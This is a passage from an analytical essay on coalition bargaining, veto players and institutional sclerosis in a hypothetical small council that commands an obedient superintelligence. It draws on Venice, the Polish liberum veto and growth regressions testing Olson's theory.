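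An obedient machine could still be used in secret, however. If it follows majority votes, a majority could order it to keep secrets from the minority. If members may consult it in private, a few could use it to plan against the rest. Open logs, as in *AI 2027*, would guard against this only until a group had enough votes to close them.

Members could also extract more by overstating what they would lose from a reform. Suppose one member would lose 5, the others would gain 60 between them, and every member must agree to the reform. The member who loses may claim a loss of 50 and ask for that much in return. If the others knew the true figure, they could safely offer 6. A superintelligence could probably estimate the loss far better than they could, but the body would first have to order it to assess members' private motives and tell their colleagues. Nearly every member would have some reason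 to vote against that order.

### What members can still withhold

Consent keeps its value however capable the superintelligence becomes. Although it can replace workers, it cannot replace a vote without changing the rule it obeys.

In a body of twelve under majority rule, a proposer needs six allies among the other eleven. If those eleven act separately, none of them can demand much, because the proposer can turn to someone else. But if six of them agree to vote only as a bloc, the proposer and the remaining five have six votes, one short of a majority, so nothing passes without the bloc. If the proposal is worth 60 to its supporters, the bloc can ask for nearly all of that.

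Such a bloc is fragile because the proposer needs only one defector. An equal split of 60 gives each bloc member 10, and the proposer could offer one of them 20 and keep most of the rest. The bloc has to make a defector lose more than they gain, perhaps by shutting them out of every later deal. Six people who see one another's votes may well manage this. The bloc would be harder to break if the machine enforced its agreement.

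Controlling the agenda is a separate source of power. Suppose three blocs of four members each must choose among three plans, X, Y and Z. Bloc A ranks them X, Y, Z. Bloc B ranks them Y, Z, X, and bloc C ranks them Z, X, Y. The members prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by eight votes to four, so every plan loses to another.

Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the winner, whether or not members have superintelligent advisers, though the order needed is different in each case. If members simply vote for the plan they like better at each step, a chair who wants X puts Y against Z first. Y wins and then loses to X. Members with a superintelligent adviser would look ahead. Bloc B would see that a vote for Y leads to X, its worst outcome, and would vote for Z, which then beats X. But the chair could anticipate that and put X against Z first, with the winner facing Y. Everyone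 can see that Y would lose to X in the final round but beat Z, so the first vote is in effect a choice between X and Y, and X wins.

The last source of leverage is access to the machine. A council can't vote on every order, so it would presumably let committees or single members direct the machine in particular fields. A member with authority over construction in orbit could then delay a colleague's project without a vote. In Harrison's account, theft was possible because the dictator had to delegate control of state assets to managers and workers, and delegation inside a commanding body would create a similar opportunity for abuse. The majority could take the authority back unless the member's allies stopped it. Access would also work well as a selective incentive, because a ruling bloc could give loyal members private advice and generous machine time and withhold both from anyone who voted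 against it.

### Blocs, staff and outsiders

Very different groups would hold these levers. Blocs of members are the most dangerous because they hold the votes. Stephan's description of the Soviet elite suggests that such blocs might form around departments or regions. Soviet reformers complained constantly of "departmentalism", in which officials pursued the interests of their own ministry, and of "localism", in which they pursued those of their own region. These officials had different superiors, duties and things to protect, though Westerners often treated them as a single ruling class. A member in charge of research and a member who speaks for a continent might likewise come to pursue different interests, even if they started with identical views.

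Harrison adds that a few leading ministers belonged to the dictator's inner circle and also represented the producers below them. These ministers had a reason to steal an asset whenever it was worth more than their share of the long-run gains from leaving it alone. If the machine guarded the assets, members of a commanding body could not simply take them and would need other members to vote with them.

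Staff would have less bargaining power from withholding their work, because a superintelligence could draft papers, prepare briefings and keep records better than any human aide. An adviser's knowledge would be worth almost nothing, though trust is harder to replace. A member who suspects that colleagues have influenced the machine's advice may rely on one old friend to read it first, which gives that friend some say over what the member believes. Staff might also be the obvious candidates for vacant seats, so they would have a strong interest in the rules of succession long before they could vote on them.

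Outside constituencies would be weaker still. Lobbies usually offer politicians money, votes or expertise, but a member who shares in the ownership of everything needs neither money nor expertise. Outsiders' influence would therefore depend mainly on how members get their seats. If a region elects its member, its voters can threaten to choose someone else. If members serve for life and pick their own successors, outsiders can appeal only to affection, family, religion or conscience. These could still matter a great deal. A member who grew up in a small religious community may defend it for sixty years without any lobbying, while a much larger group with no friend on the council gets nothing.

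### What would be left to capture

Olson's lobbies mostly wanted income. A body with an almost unlimited supply of goods would have less reason to fight over income, so the word "rent" has to stretch to cover any advantage that people hold only because others are excluded from it. Several such advantages would survive great wealth:

- *Seats and succession.* New seats would dilute the existing votes, and replacements matter even more. A majority of seven to five disappears if one of its seats passes to the other side, so every vacancy would concern the whole body.
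- *Priority in computing power.* However many computers the body has, two members who each want most of them this year can't both have them. Faster computers would also make larger projects possible, so the queue might never clear.
- *Land and space.* A particular coastline, city or holy site exists only once. Space offers far more room, but the reachable part is finite, and some aims grow to fill whatever is available. Someone who wants as many people as possible to live by a certain faith always has a use for another planet.
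- *Status.* Twelve members can all be rich, but only one of them can be first.
- *Exemptions.* If everyone else's conversations with the machine are open to inspection, private ones are valuable. The same goes for exemption from a limit on family size or from a ban on some technology.
- *Protected ways of life.* Members might want to preserve a language, a landscape, a religion or a trade that people still carry on by hand.

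Protection of this kind comes closest to the behaviour Olson worried about, because it can block change for everyone. A community that only wants its own land imposes little on others, but one might also want its neighbours to give up a new technology so that its children don't leave. Its champion on the council would probably see this demand as conservation and be offended to hear it called rent-seeking.

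### Whether abundance would end the contest

Few people would plausibly bother to fight over any of this, because someone who already has everything money can buy gains little from a larger share. As that gain shrinks, fewer coalitions should be worth organising.

How far it shrinks depends on how quickly people become satisfied. Suppose seven of twelve members vote to divide everything among themselves, so that each one's share rises from a twelfth to a seventh. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling adds the same amount, each of the seven gains ln(12/7), or about 0.54, however large the total wealth is. If satisfaction instead approaches a fixed limit, so that wealth w yields 1 − 1/w, each gains 5/T, where T is the total wealth. That is about 0.04 when the total is 120 and 0.0004 when it is 12,000. Abundance would therefore weaken the incentive to take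 other members' shares only for those whose satisfaction has a limit.

Organising would also take less effort. If the body's rules allowed it, members could use a superintelligence to find allies, draft the bargain and work out the order of votes in moments. Coalitions could therefore keep forming over small gains, as long as those gains outweighed the effort.

Rulers who care about rank might also prefer not to share the abundance. Stephan's paper opens by quoting the argument in George Orwell's *1984* that general wealth would destroy a hierarchical society because the most obvious form of inequality would vanish. The rulers in the novel therefore keep people poor through constant war. Stephan makes a related point about the Soviet Union, where the underground economy relieved some of the official economy's shortages but threatened the elite's monopoly over distributing scarce goods. The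 leadership's responses became increasingly radical. Members of a commanding body could also create scarcity, by reserving a cheap medical treatment or a new technology for people they favour.

The best objection to the optimistic case is that some things are scarce by nature, including choices that cannot be divided up. The optimists are probably right that twelve members can each have a planet to arrange as they like, but the body must still either allow people to create new kinds of minds or forbid it, and either let settlers leave its control or keep them in. Members who disagree about such choices will need one another's votes for as long as the body lasts, and extra wealth will not let both sides have their way.

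## How accumulated bargains turn into paralysis

Members who need one another's votes will offer something in return, and the easiest thing to offer is a promise about later decisions. Suppose six members want to build new cities and need a seventh vote. The seventh member cares about a particular coastline, so the six promise that nobody will ever build there without that member's consent. The deal harms hardly anyone, and the cities go ahead. But the promise remains in force after the vote, and every later plan that affects the coast needs one more person's agreement. A body that lasts for centuries could make thousands of such promises.

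### How promises become vetoes

In political science, a veto player is a person or group that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses the idea to compare very different political systems. In Greece a new law needs only the consent of parliament, while in the United States it needs the House, the Senate and usually the President. Each veto player accepts only policies it prefers to the existing one, so a new policy can pass only if all of them prefer it. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of policies that could pass, but never enlarge it. Tsebelis concludes that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart.

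Suppose that every bloc must agree to a reform, and that each has an independent 80% chance of gaining from it. The reform passes 33% of the time with five blocs, 11% with ten and about 1% with twenty, even though each bloc would approve four reforms out of five.

Real blocs might do better, because their interests often overlap. Say the body spends 50% of its computing power on research, and three blocs would prefer 10%, 25% and 40%. Each accepts any figure closer to its own preference than 50% is. The 10% bloc accepts anything below 50%, and the 40% bloc accepts only figures between 30% and 50%, so the two can agree on any figure in that narrower range. Giving the 25% bloc a veto doesn't shrink the range, because it too would accept every figure in it. In Tsebelis's terms, the outer blocs "absorb" the one between them. Twenty blocs that fell into five groups with identical interests would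 therefore pass the reform 33% of the time, just as five blocs would.

When a body votes by majority, no member has a formal veto, but a lasting alliance gives each of its members one in practice. Suppose each of twelve members has an independent 80% chance of gaining from a reform. If any seven votes are enough, the reform passes about 98% of the time. If the same seven always govern together and act only when all of them approve, it passes 21% of the time. If all twelve must agree, it passes 7% of the time. Tsebelis makes the same point about parliaments, where a fixed coalition turns each of its parties into a veto player.

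The European Union moved in the opposite direction. Its governments had long followed a norm of unanimity in the Council of Ministers, and the Single European Act of 1987 introduced voting by qualified majority. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. The new rule may not fully explain this, since governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably wanted the market already.

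Any seven members of the commanding body could break the promise about the coast, but they would hesitate because nobody would trade them a vote for a promise again. Once most members hold promises of their own, most will vote for a rule that protects all such promises. They might order the superintelligence to refuse any instruction that breaches a recorded agreement unless the beneficiary consents. Under human governments, old privileges sometimes lapse because officials forget them or stop enforcing them, but an obedient machine would remember and enforce every clause.

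The agreements would also fill the agenda. A superintelligence could draft a reform in moments, but the members would still have to decide whether they wanted it. If they can give proper thought to a hundred questions a year, and each agreement comes up for review every ten years, a thousand agreements would take up all their time. They could let old agreements continue without review, or leave the minor ones to the superintelligence. But to delegate the minor ones, they would have to agree on which ones were minor, and the coast's guardian would object to including agreements about the coast.

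### Why people refuse reforms they would later like

Blocs may also reject a reform that would benefit them because they don't know that it would. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show how this can happen even if everyone is rational and nobody minds risk. In their example, scaled here to 100 people, a reform makes 60 people better off by 0.2 each and the other 40 worse off by 0.2 each. Forty of the winners already work in the industry that will expand, so they know they will gain. The remaining 60 people work in the industry that will shrink. Of these, 20 will gain and 40 will lose, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

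Each of the sixty therefore has one chance in three of gaining 0.2 and two chances in three of losing it, for an expected loss of about 0.067. All of them vote no, and the reform fails even though sixty of the hundred people would have gained from it.

Uncertainty can also lead people to pass a reform that most of them come to regret. But once a reform is in force, people find out how it affects them and can repeal it. If they reject a reform, they don't find out how it would have affected them, so they go on rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this kind of uncertainty favours the status quo. They use it to explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed freer trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, and then became its firmest defenders.

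Antonio Ciccone's 2004 reply, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, makes this asymmetry look weaker. Once a reform is in force, people have a reason to move into the activities it rewards. Those who move will vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known from the start how it would affect them. Reforms that pass by mistake may therefore survive more often than the 1991 argument implies.

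A superintelligence could forecast who would gain from a reform. Under majority rule, this would help some good reforms pass, but under unanimity it could block them. In the earlier example, one member loses 5 from a reform and the other eleven gain 60 between them. If nobody knows who will lose, each member expects to gain about 4.6, and all twelve approve. If the superintelligence identifies the loser, that member has a reason to veto the reform unless the others offer compensation.

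### Venice closes its council

Members can also protect their bargains by controlling who joins, as those of Venice's Great Council did at the end of the thirteenth century. The Council, a parliament of rich merchants founded in 1172, limited the power of the doge, the city's ruler. Long-distance trade kept making new families rich, and many of them won seats. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, traced 8,178 names in the surviving council lists from 1261 to 1296. By the 1290s, 50 new families held 13% of the seats, while 47 of the original 162 had none. Even the Falier family, which had given Venice two doges, fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

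Venice's powerful families tried to make their position permanent in four motions that failed between 1286 and 1296, then succeeded on 28 February 1297. The new rule gave control of elections to the Council of Forty, which older families dominated. Anyone who had sat in the Great Council during the previous four years could return with only 12 of the Forty's votes, while most outsiders faced much greater obstacles. From 1310 a newcomer needed votes from 30 of the Forty and two-thirds of the Great Council. In 1319 the Great Council stopped electing new members, and in 1323 it reserved seats for men whose fathers and grandfathers had held them. Over the next decade the nobles also shut commoners out of the most profitable sea trade.

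Before it closed, the council grew from about 415 members to about 950, because the insiders admitted families who might otherwise have threatened the new system. Some of those left out rebelled. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono forced his way into the chamber with eleven associates, and the authorities executed all twelve that night. An armed rising in 1310 nearly succeeded. The council responded by setting up the Council of Ten, a secretive body that hunted down the rebels and gradually took whatever powers it needed. Puga and Trefler think the closure probably provoked these rebellions, though some historians blame personal grievances or feuds between clans.

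After 1323, families dropped out of the council at about a ninth of the earlier rate. Venice is therefore good evidence that a ruling group can seal itself off through a series of votes, each making the next easier. It is much weaker evidence of paralysis, because the nobles acted fast when they felt threatened and the republic survived until 1797.

A commanding body could close itself without admitting anyone first, because it would have no revolt to fear. It would also lack the pressure behind the one later reopening that Puga and Trefler mention. In 1381, the council admitted families who had made large contributions to the Battle of Chioggia, when Venice was fighting for its survival.

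### A veto for every deputy

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth suffered more obviously from deadlock. The *liberum veto* (free veto) let any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, stop a law, and from the mid-seventeenth century a single objection also cancelled everything else the session had passed. About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763. Of these, 53 passed no laws, and the veto disrupted 32 of those. In 1688 the Sejm broke up before it had elected its presiding officer.

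The liberum veto began as a reasonable protection for minorities. In ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto*, the historian Mindaugas Šapoka explains that deputies arrived with instructions from their local assemblies, so an objection usually expressed the wishes of a whole district. It made the majority reconsider. Later, rival factions used the veto against each other.

Deputies to the Sejm could seldom hold out alone. After objecting, they left the hall or had their patrons' men hurry them out, because anyone who stayed would face persuasion and threats. The majority then searched the city for the missing deputy and sometimes posted guards at the gates. If the objection came from an unimportant district whose deputies sat at the back, the Sejm could pretend not to hear it. Under a unanimity rule, an obedient superintelligence would register every objection, and the objector would not need a patron's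 help.

The nobles could get around their own rule when the throne was vacant or the state was in serious danger, by holding a "confederated" Sejm, which decided by majority. One such Sejm abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. By then Russia, Prussia and Austria had annexed part of the country, and Russia had spent years defending the veto to keep its neighbour weak. A second partition followed in 1793, and the state disappeared in 1795.

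Šapoka doubts that abolishing the veto earlier would have saved the Commonwealth. Even when the Sejm passed a law, local assemblies might refuse to approve it and nobles might fail to carry it out. When a Sejm collapsed, those assemblies made the most urgent decisions themselves. The veto was one weakness among several, and foreign bribes made it worse. A body that commands superintelligence would face no foreign bribery, but it would also lack the foreign danger that presumably helped persuade the nobles to give up their veto.

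### Whether secure rulers block change

A commanding body with nothing to fear may not become obstructive. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that rulers oppose innovation because they might lose their position, even though a richer country provides more to tax. New industries can enrich rivals or cause unrest in places where the ruler has no soldiers.

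In their model, μ measures the ruler's advantage over challengers. Innovation multiplies output by α, and γ measures how much of the ruler's advantage depends on leaving things as they are. A ruler who innovates keeps power with probability ½ + μ. One who blocks innovation keeps power with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1), where α − 1 is subtracted because citizens want a ruler who would bring the higher output. Both probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1. The ruler innovates if α times the first probability is at least equal to the second.

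With invented values of 1.1 for α and 3 for γ, the model gives these results:

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of keeping power after innovating | Chance of keeping power after blocking | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | Innovate |
| 0.1 | 60% | 70% | Block |
| 0.25 | 75% | 100% | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Innovate |

A ruler with no advantage over rivals innovates to avoid being replaced. A ruler nobody can remove also innovates, because more output brings more revenue and no danger. Rulers in between have reason to fear change and are strong enough to block it.

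Acemoglu and Robinson use this pattern to interpret the nineteenth century. British landowners were fairly secure and let industry grow, and German landowners did the same once they had allied with industrialists. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared for their position and resisted industrialization. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that the Austro-Hungarian state came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson call this reading speculative, and it is hard to measure how secure an aristocracy felt without looking at how it behaved.

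They also doubt Olson's view that groups block change to protect their income, because a group powerful enough to block a change, and to stay powerful afterwards, could allow it and take a share of the gains. They say the British aristocracy accepted industrialisation even though it lowered the value of land.

A commanding body that nobody can overthrow belongs in the last row of the table, so the model predicts that it would welcome innovation. In the model, an outside threat also discourages rulers from blocking innovation, because a backward country is easier to invade. The body would face no such threat, but in the model a ruler in the last row welcomes innovation even without one.

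The body as a whole is invulnerable, but its ruling faction can still lose power, as the Tsar could. If one vacancy or defection could end its majority, the faction may judge every reform by its effect on the next vote. Suppose a new medical treatment would raise the value of everything the body owns by 10%, but would also keep an ailing opponent alive. If this cut the faction's chance of staying in control from 90% to 70%, its expected return would fall from 0.9 to 0.77 of the current value of those holdings, and it would block the treatment.

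In the model, rulers block change less when they have less to lose by leaving power. A partial remedy is therefore to limit what a majority can take from the minority, so that losing the majority matters less. The body might go further and give every member a veto over changes to their own position. Members would then have no reason to fear replacement, but any reform that affected those positions would need the consent of many more members.

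The harm from this would depend on why members refuse change. Those who had blocked it only out of fear would rarely use a secure veto. A member who wants to preserve a landscape or a religion would still use it, and a share of the gains would do little to compensate for the loss. Olson's forecast therefore seems more convincing for a body whose members have strong and conflicting attachments than for one whose members mainly want to stay in power.

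### Decay without factions

A government might also become harder to change even without interest groups. In the Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares governments to large software systems. As programmers add features and adapt a system to new machines, parts that once worked separately come to depend on one another. Each further change takes more work because it may break something elsewhere, so programmers make fewer of them. They can reorganise the code to make it flexible again for a while, but they nearly always end up replacing the whole system.

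Hanson sees similar decay in legal systems, and cites the Roman emperor Justinian's simplification of Roman law as a successful reorganisation. He also notes that older firms grow more slowly than young ones, though they are no more likely to die. He asks whether a world government would decay too, and whether keeping it simple and modular would prevent this, but does not claim to know. These comparisons don't settle the question. Older firms, for example, may grow slowly because they have already won most of their customers rather than because they have decayed.

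A superintelligence would be very good at the technical part of this problem, because it could track how millions of rules affect one another and rewrite them in a simpler form. But the holders of any privilege it removed would have to agree, and a rewrite that preserved every privilege would leave the same vetoes in a tidier legal code. Hanson's kind of rot would therefore probably matter less than Olson's to a body that commands superintelligence, except where members used complexity to hide what they were protecting.

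### What deadlock would cost and what it might prevent

In an ordinary state, deadlock soon hurts people because officials need new budgets and decisions to keep services going. A superintelligence could keep growing food, treating the sick and guarding against attack under the commanding body's existing orders, so members might be unable to agree on anything for fifty years and still live comfortably.

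Paralysis would harm whoever needed the orders to change. Suppose the body had once banned a treatment for fear of side effects, and later research showed the treatment to be safe. People would go on dying of a curable disease until the last objector gave way. Their deaths would be a failure of the system, although each member could say that daily life was running well. In the thread that Marginal Revolution quotes, Klein argues that American governments fear blame for small risks and so run much larger ones by leaving problems unsolved. Members of a commanding body would have no voters to fear, but an objector might still prefer the familiar harm to one they could be blamed for.

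If the top of the body deadlocked, others could still make decisions. Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to make law when a political system cannot, much as the Polish local assemblies did. In a commanding body, power would probably pass to members who already directed the superintelligence in particular fields. Some might also pass to the superintelligence itself, which would have to interpret old orders, and the members might disagree about what they or their predecessors had meant.

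Vetoes can also protect people. Li, Roland and Xie (2023), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, model a king's council in which any member may fight for the throne, and the winner may seize the property of the others unless enough of them object. Under any rule short of unanimity, the king can rob at least one member. The throne is then worth fighting for, and staying out of the fight does not keep anyone safe, so the whole council may end up in permanent conflict. Giving each member a veto against his own persecution removes this reason to fight. The veto also tends to last, because every member would have to agree to end it.

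The model assumes that members can barely trust one another or make binding deals, which may be too pessimistic for twelve people with a machine that could enforce their contracts. But the danger it describes would be real in a body whose majority could order the superintelligence to imprison or kill the minority. Li and colleagues' argument supports a veto against persecution but does not require one over roads or medical research. That distinction would be hard to maintain, because a member about to lose a cherished privilege might sincerely regard the loss as persecution.

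Hanson's other worry also makes deadlock look better. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he argues that existing forms of government seem too inept to run the world, and that a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. He worries more about a competent one with bad values. His example is futarchy, his own proposal, in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy whose goals were to preserve itself and please its residents might suppress every rival while humanity, though comfortable, shrank towards extinction.

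Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance* adds that better methods of government would widen the gap between good and bad outcomes, because places with harmful goals would decline faster and places with sensible goals would do much better. Hanson expects this variety to be useful in the long run, though the transition might be painful. A single commanding body would remove this variety, because everyone would live with the same goals.

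A decaying human government loses the ability to change its plans and to carry them out. A deadlocked commanding body would lose only the ability to change its plans, because the superintelligence would carry out the body's last orders as capably as ever. Both of Hanson's fears could then come true at once. Paralysis would preserve a harmful goal if the members had agreed on one before they deadlocked, but it might keep them from doing something terrible if they had agreed on modest goals and then fallen out.

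Whether vetoes help on balance depends on how the harm from bad decisions compares with the benefit from good ones. Suppose each of twelve members independently approves a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.5. Majority rule passes 98% of the good proposals and 39% of the bad. Unanimity passes 7% of the good and almost none of the bad. If good and bad proposals are equally common, majority rule does better unless the average bad proposal's harm is more than about 2.4 times the average good one's benefit.

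Most ordinary mistakes probably fall below that ratio, since a majority can notice and reverse them. An order to kill the minority, or to launch settlers who can never be called back, could exceed it many times over. This favours strong vetoes on irreversible acts and weak vetoes on everything else, if the members can agree on which acts are irreversible.

Vetoes protect only the people who hold them. A plan that enriches all twelve members at the expense of everyone else would pass under either rule. Under unanimity, any one member who profited from it could then block its repeal.

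## What the evidence says about stability and decline

Venice and Poland are only two cases, and two others could probably be found that suggest the opposite. Economists and political scientists have therefore tested Olson's theory on larger samples, mostly with regressions, which estimate how an outcome such as growth varies with one factor when other measured factors stay the same. None of the samples includes a ruling body without rivals. Old autocracies come closest, so the most relevant evidence comes from comparing autocracies of different ages.

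### Old and young American states

Olson's own regressions compared American states, which share a currency and a federal constitution but differ greatly in age. He counted each state's age from its admission to the Union, except that he counted the former Confederate states' ages from the end of the Civil War, on the view that Reconstruction had rebuilt their institutions. According to Heckelman, three correlations matched the theory's predictions: older states had more union members, older states grew more slowly, and states with more union members had slower income growth. Olson and Kwang Choi found the link between age and slow growth for both total income and income per person in two overlapping periods, 1946–78 and 1965–78.

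Restarting the clock for the former Confederacy makes the evidence harder to interpret, because the region was also the poorest part of the country. It therefore had room for catch-up growth, partly because new capital earns more where there is little of it. *Economic Growth and Convergence Across the United States* (1990) uses state data going back to 1840 and reports clear evidence of this catch-up.

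Catch-up growth can easily be mistaken for an effect of youth. For example, if a hypothetical state with half the national average income closes 2% of the gap each year, measured in logarithms, it grows about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than average, whatever its lobbies are doing. If the poor states are also the "young" ones, and the regression leaves out starting income, the estimated effect of youth can include the whole 1.4 points.

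Migration makes the comparison harder still. Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?* (1988), repeated the test with twentieth-century data and found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly, other things being equal. Younger states also tended to have relatively large governments, although Olson expected government to expand as lobbies accumulated. Oates and Wallis could reproduce Olson's result only by attributing all population movement to the forces he described. Migration out of an old state supports Olson if people left because union rules or licensing kept them out of good jobs, but not if they left for a sunnier climate. It is impossible to tell why they left from population figures alone.

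In 1988, Virginia Gray and David Lowery rebuilt Olson's model of state growth with fuller measures of interest groups and found effects quite different from those he had predicted. *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?* (Brace, Cohen and colleagues, 1989) is an exchange between Paul Brace and Youssef Cohen and Gray and Lowery over whether the new model was any better. Brace and Cohen objected that it overstated the importance of the number of groups and omitted crucial outside influences on growth. Gray and Lowery defended it.

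The relationship between interest groups and growth may not be linear, which would help explain why linear tests disagree. Cole (2014), in *Short- and long-term growth effects of special interest groups in the U.S*, followed 48 states from 1975 to 2004 and measured group strength by the share of employees in unions, which ranged from 3.8% to 38.7%. Higher membership was associated with faster long-run growth up to about 15.8%, and with slower growth above that level. The full effect took about eight years to appear. Cole controlled for initial income, which partly addresses the catch-up problem. But union membership is a poor measure of the strength of bankers, doctors or property developers, and it could not measure factions in a ruling council.

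McLaughlin and Wong use state age in another way in *Estimating the Cost of Regulatory Accumulation* (2024). They counted restrictive terms, such as "shall" and "must", in the administrative rules of 46 states. They then used age as an "instrument", a variable that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. In their data, each additional year of age was associated with about 0.4% more restrictions. Using only the variation in restrictions that age predicts, they estimated that 10% more restrictions lowered a state's total personal income by 0.469%, or about a sixth of average growth in 2022.

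McLaughlin and Wong's result depends on the claim that age affects growth today only through accumulated interest groups and the rules they obtain, which a sceptic would dispute. Age is also a weak predictor of regulation by the usual statistical standard, and a method that allows for this gives a very wide range of losses, from about 0.1% to about 5%. To check whether age was merely a proxy for region, they replaced it with geography, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. But the estimate based on longitude was almost the same size as the one based on age, only less precise, so the check does little to rule out a regional explanation.

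The main outcome is growth in a single year, 2021–22, when average transfer income per person fell by about 12% as pandemic payments ended. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a state 100 years older than another grew about two percentage points more slowly that year. If that gap lasted fifty years, the older state's economy would be little more than a third of the size it would otherwise have reached. Actual gaps between states have tended to shrink, so if the effect exists, it is very unlikely to stay that large permanently.

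### Counting groups across countries

Countries differ from one another more than American states do, so a real effect should be easier to see among them. In *Special-Interest Groups and Growth*, Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2011) compiled counts of interest groups in 86 countries at two points in time, for a total of 169 observations. Countries with more groups grew more slowly. Their capital stock and productivity also grew more slowly, as expected from the theory.

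This is fairly direct support for Olson, since it measures groups rather than inferring them from a country's age. But slow growth could also lead groups to form, because firms and workers in a stagnating economy have more reason to organise and ask for protection. A correlation between groups and slow growth would appear in either case.

The number of groups is also only a rough guide to their power. Unger and Van Waarden (1999), in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth*, argue that more associations do not mean more political influence, and that associations can help an economy. A country where one steel association writes the tariff law would have a lower count than a country where five quarrel, even though the single association has more power. In a commanding body, a bloc of seven of the twelve members would count as one group but could decide everything.

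In a 1993 book on Italian regions, the political scientist Robert Putnam gave a reason to expect the opposite of Olson's result. He argued that people who join associations learn to trust one another, which improves both government and the economy. *Social capital and regional economic growth* (Beugelsdijk and van Schaik, 2003) found some support for this. Among 54 European regions, those with more activity in associations tended to grow faster between 1950 and 1998. But *Does social capital have an economic payoff?* (1997), which covered 29 market economies, found that membership in formal groups was not linked to greater trust or better economic performance.

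The effects of choirs and cartels may cancel out when researchers count them together. Trust within a commanding body could also have opposing effects. It might help twelve members keep an agreement to limit wasteful projects, but it would equally help seven of them keep an agreement against the other five.

Heckelman and Wilson (2014), in *Interest Groups and the "Rise and Decline" of Growth*, found that countries with more groups had more stable growth. This would make sense if groups, like vetoes, obstruct sudden changes of every kind, including bad ones.

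Other researchers have returned to Olson's original idea and measured how long each country has gone without a major disruption. Kenworthy's *Are Interest Groups the Source of Our Economic Woes?* compared this with growth since 1973, adjusted for catch-up, in twenty rich countries. It counted the governments of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan and New Zealand's reforms of the late 1980s as disruptions. Counting these probably favoured Olson's theory, since Britain grew faster than Germany or Japan in the thirty years after Thatcher's election. Even so, countries with more recent disruptions did not grow faster, nor did countries with weaker unions. Twenty countries are too few to rule out a modest effect, but a strong one should have been visible.

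*Macroeconomic, Political and Institutional Factors of Economic Growth* (Zhorayev and He, 2022) uses a cruder measure on many more countries. It assumes that interest groups would be strongest in countries that had been democratic in every year from 1950 to 2000. Across 161 countries, these democracies grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than the rest from 2001 to 2018. With controls for starting income, political instability and government effectiveness, the gap fell to about half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

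With that much uncertainty, the half-point estimate is compatible with anything from a slowdown of 1.2 points a year to a slight improvement. In a separate test on sixteen economies, the long-standing democracies grew faster instead. Zhorayev and He also acknowledge that cause and effect may run the other way, because countries that have become rich are more likely to remain democratic. Their comparison group causes a further problem for Olson's theory because it combines a monarchy that has lasted a century with a country that has a coup every few years, and the theory predicts very different things about the two.

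Heckelman's mostly favourable verdict in 2007 rested on more than fifty works. McLaughlin and Wong report that, of the 28 statistical studies among them, 57% (sixteen) supported the theory, 18% gave mixed results and 25% gave no support. They caution that all of these studies show only correlations. The results would also be stronger evidence if the studies were independent of each other. Many followed Olson's approach and used the same American states or the same few rich countries, so a flaw in the approach could have affected much of the literature.

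The tally also combines studies that tested different claims. Heckelman points out that only a handful directly tested whether interest groups accumulate in stable societies. Most tested whether groups slow growth, or whether stability does. Accumulation is the first thing a commanding body has to worry about, and it has the least evidence.

In *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, Hager (2020) examined the disagreement with a meta-regression, which tests whether features of earlier studies predict their results. Hager concluded that the theory is too broad and complex for econometric methods to capture, and that a proper test would also have to examine a country's institutions. That may well be right, but it weakens the sixteen supportive regressions as much as the unfavourable ones.

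### When autocracies grow old

Grier and Munger separated the effect of a regime's age from the effect of its type. Their sample contains 5,866 country-years, each covering one country in one year. They classified a country as an autocracy in any year when it scored at least 5 out of 10 on the autocracy scale in Polity IV, a database of political regimes, and about 45% of the observations met that test. The same database gave them the age of each regime. They then estimated growth in income per person with this equation, which also includes a separate adjustment for each calendar year:

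Growth = 1.37 + 0.218G − 0.901A + 0.0167T − 0.00011T² + A(0.0512T − 0.00082T²)

G is the previous year's growth, T is the regime's age in years, and A is 1 for an autocracy and 0 for any other regime. The squared terms allow the effect of age to rise and then fall, and the last bracket gives autocracies their own curve. The table gives the calculated difference in annual growth, in percentage points, from a brand-new regime that is not an autocracy and had the same growth in the previous year.

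| Age of regime | Autocracy | Other regime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | −0.9 | 0 |
| 10 years | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 20 years | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| 35 years | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| 50 years | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 70 years | −0.7 | +0.6 |

New autocracies start almost a point behind other regimes of the same age. They have nearly caught up at about 30 years, but by 70 they are 1.3 points behind. The autocracy curve peaks at about 36 years. Grier and Munger put the peak for other regimes at around 100 years, though their published coefficients imply about 76. Whichever figure is right, the decline that follows is slow, and they see little sign of sclerosis in democracies.

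Grier and Munger's findings fit poorly with Olson's 1982 book, which was mainly about democracies. They conclude that sclerosis either does not affect democracies or affects them too little to be a primary explanation of growth. The decline in autocracies after 36 years looks more like what Olson predicted for stable democracies, but it appears in regimes with a small ruling group.

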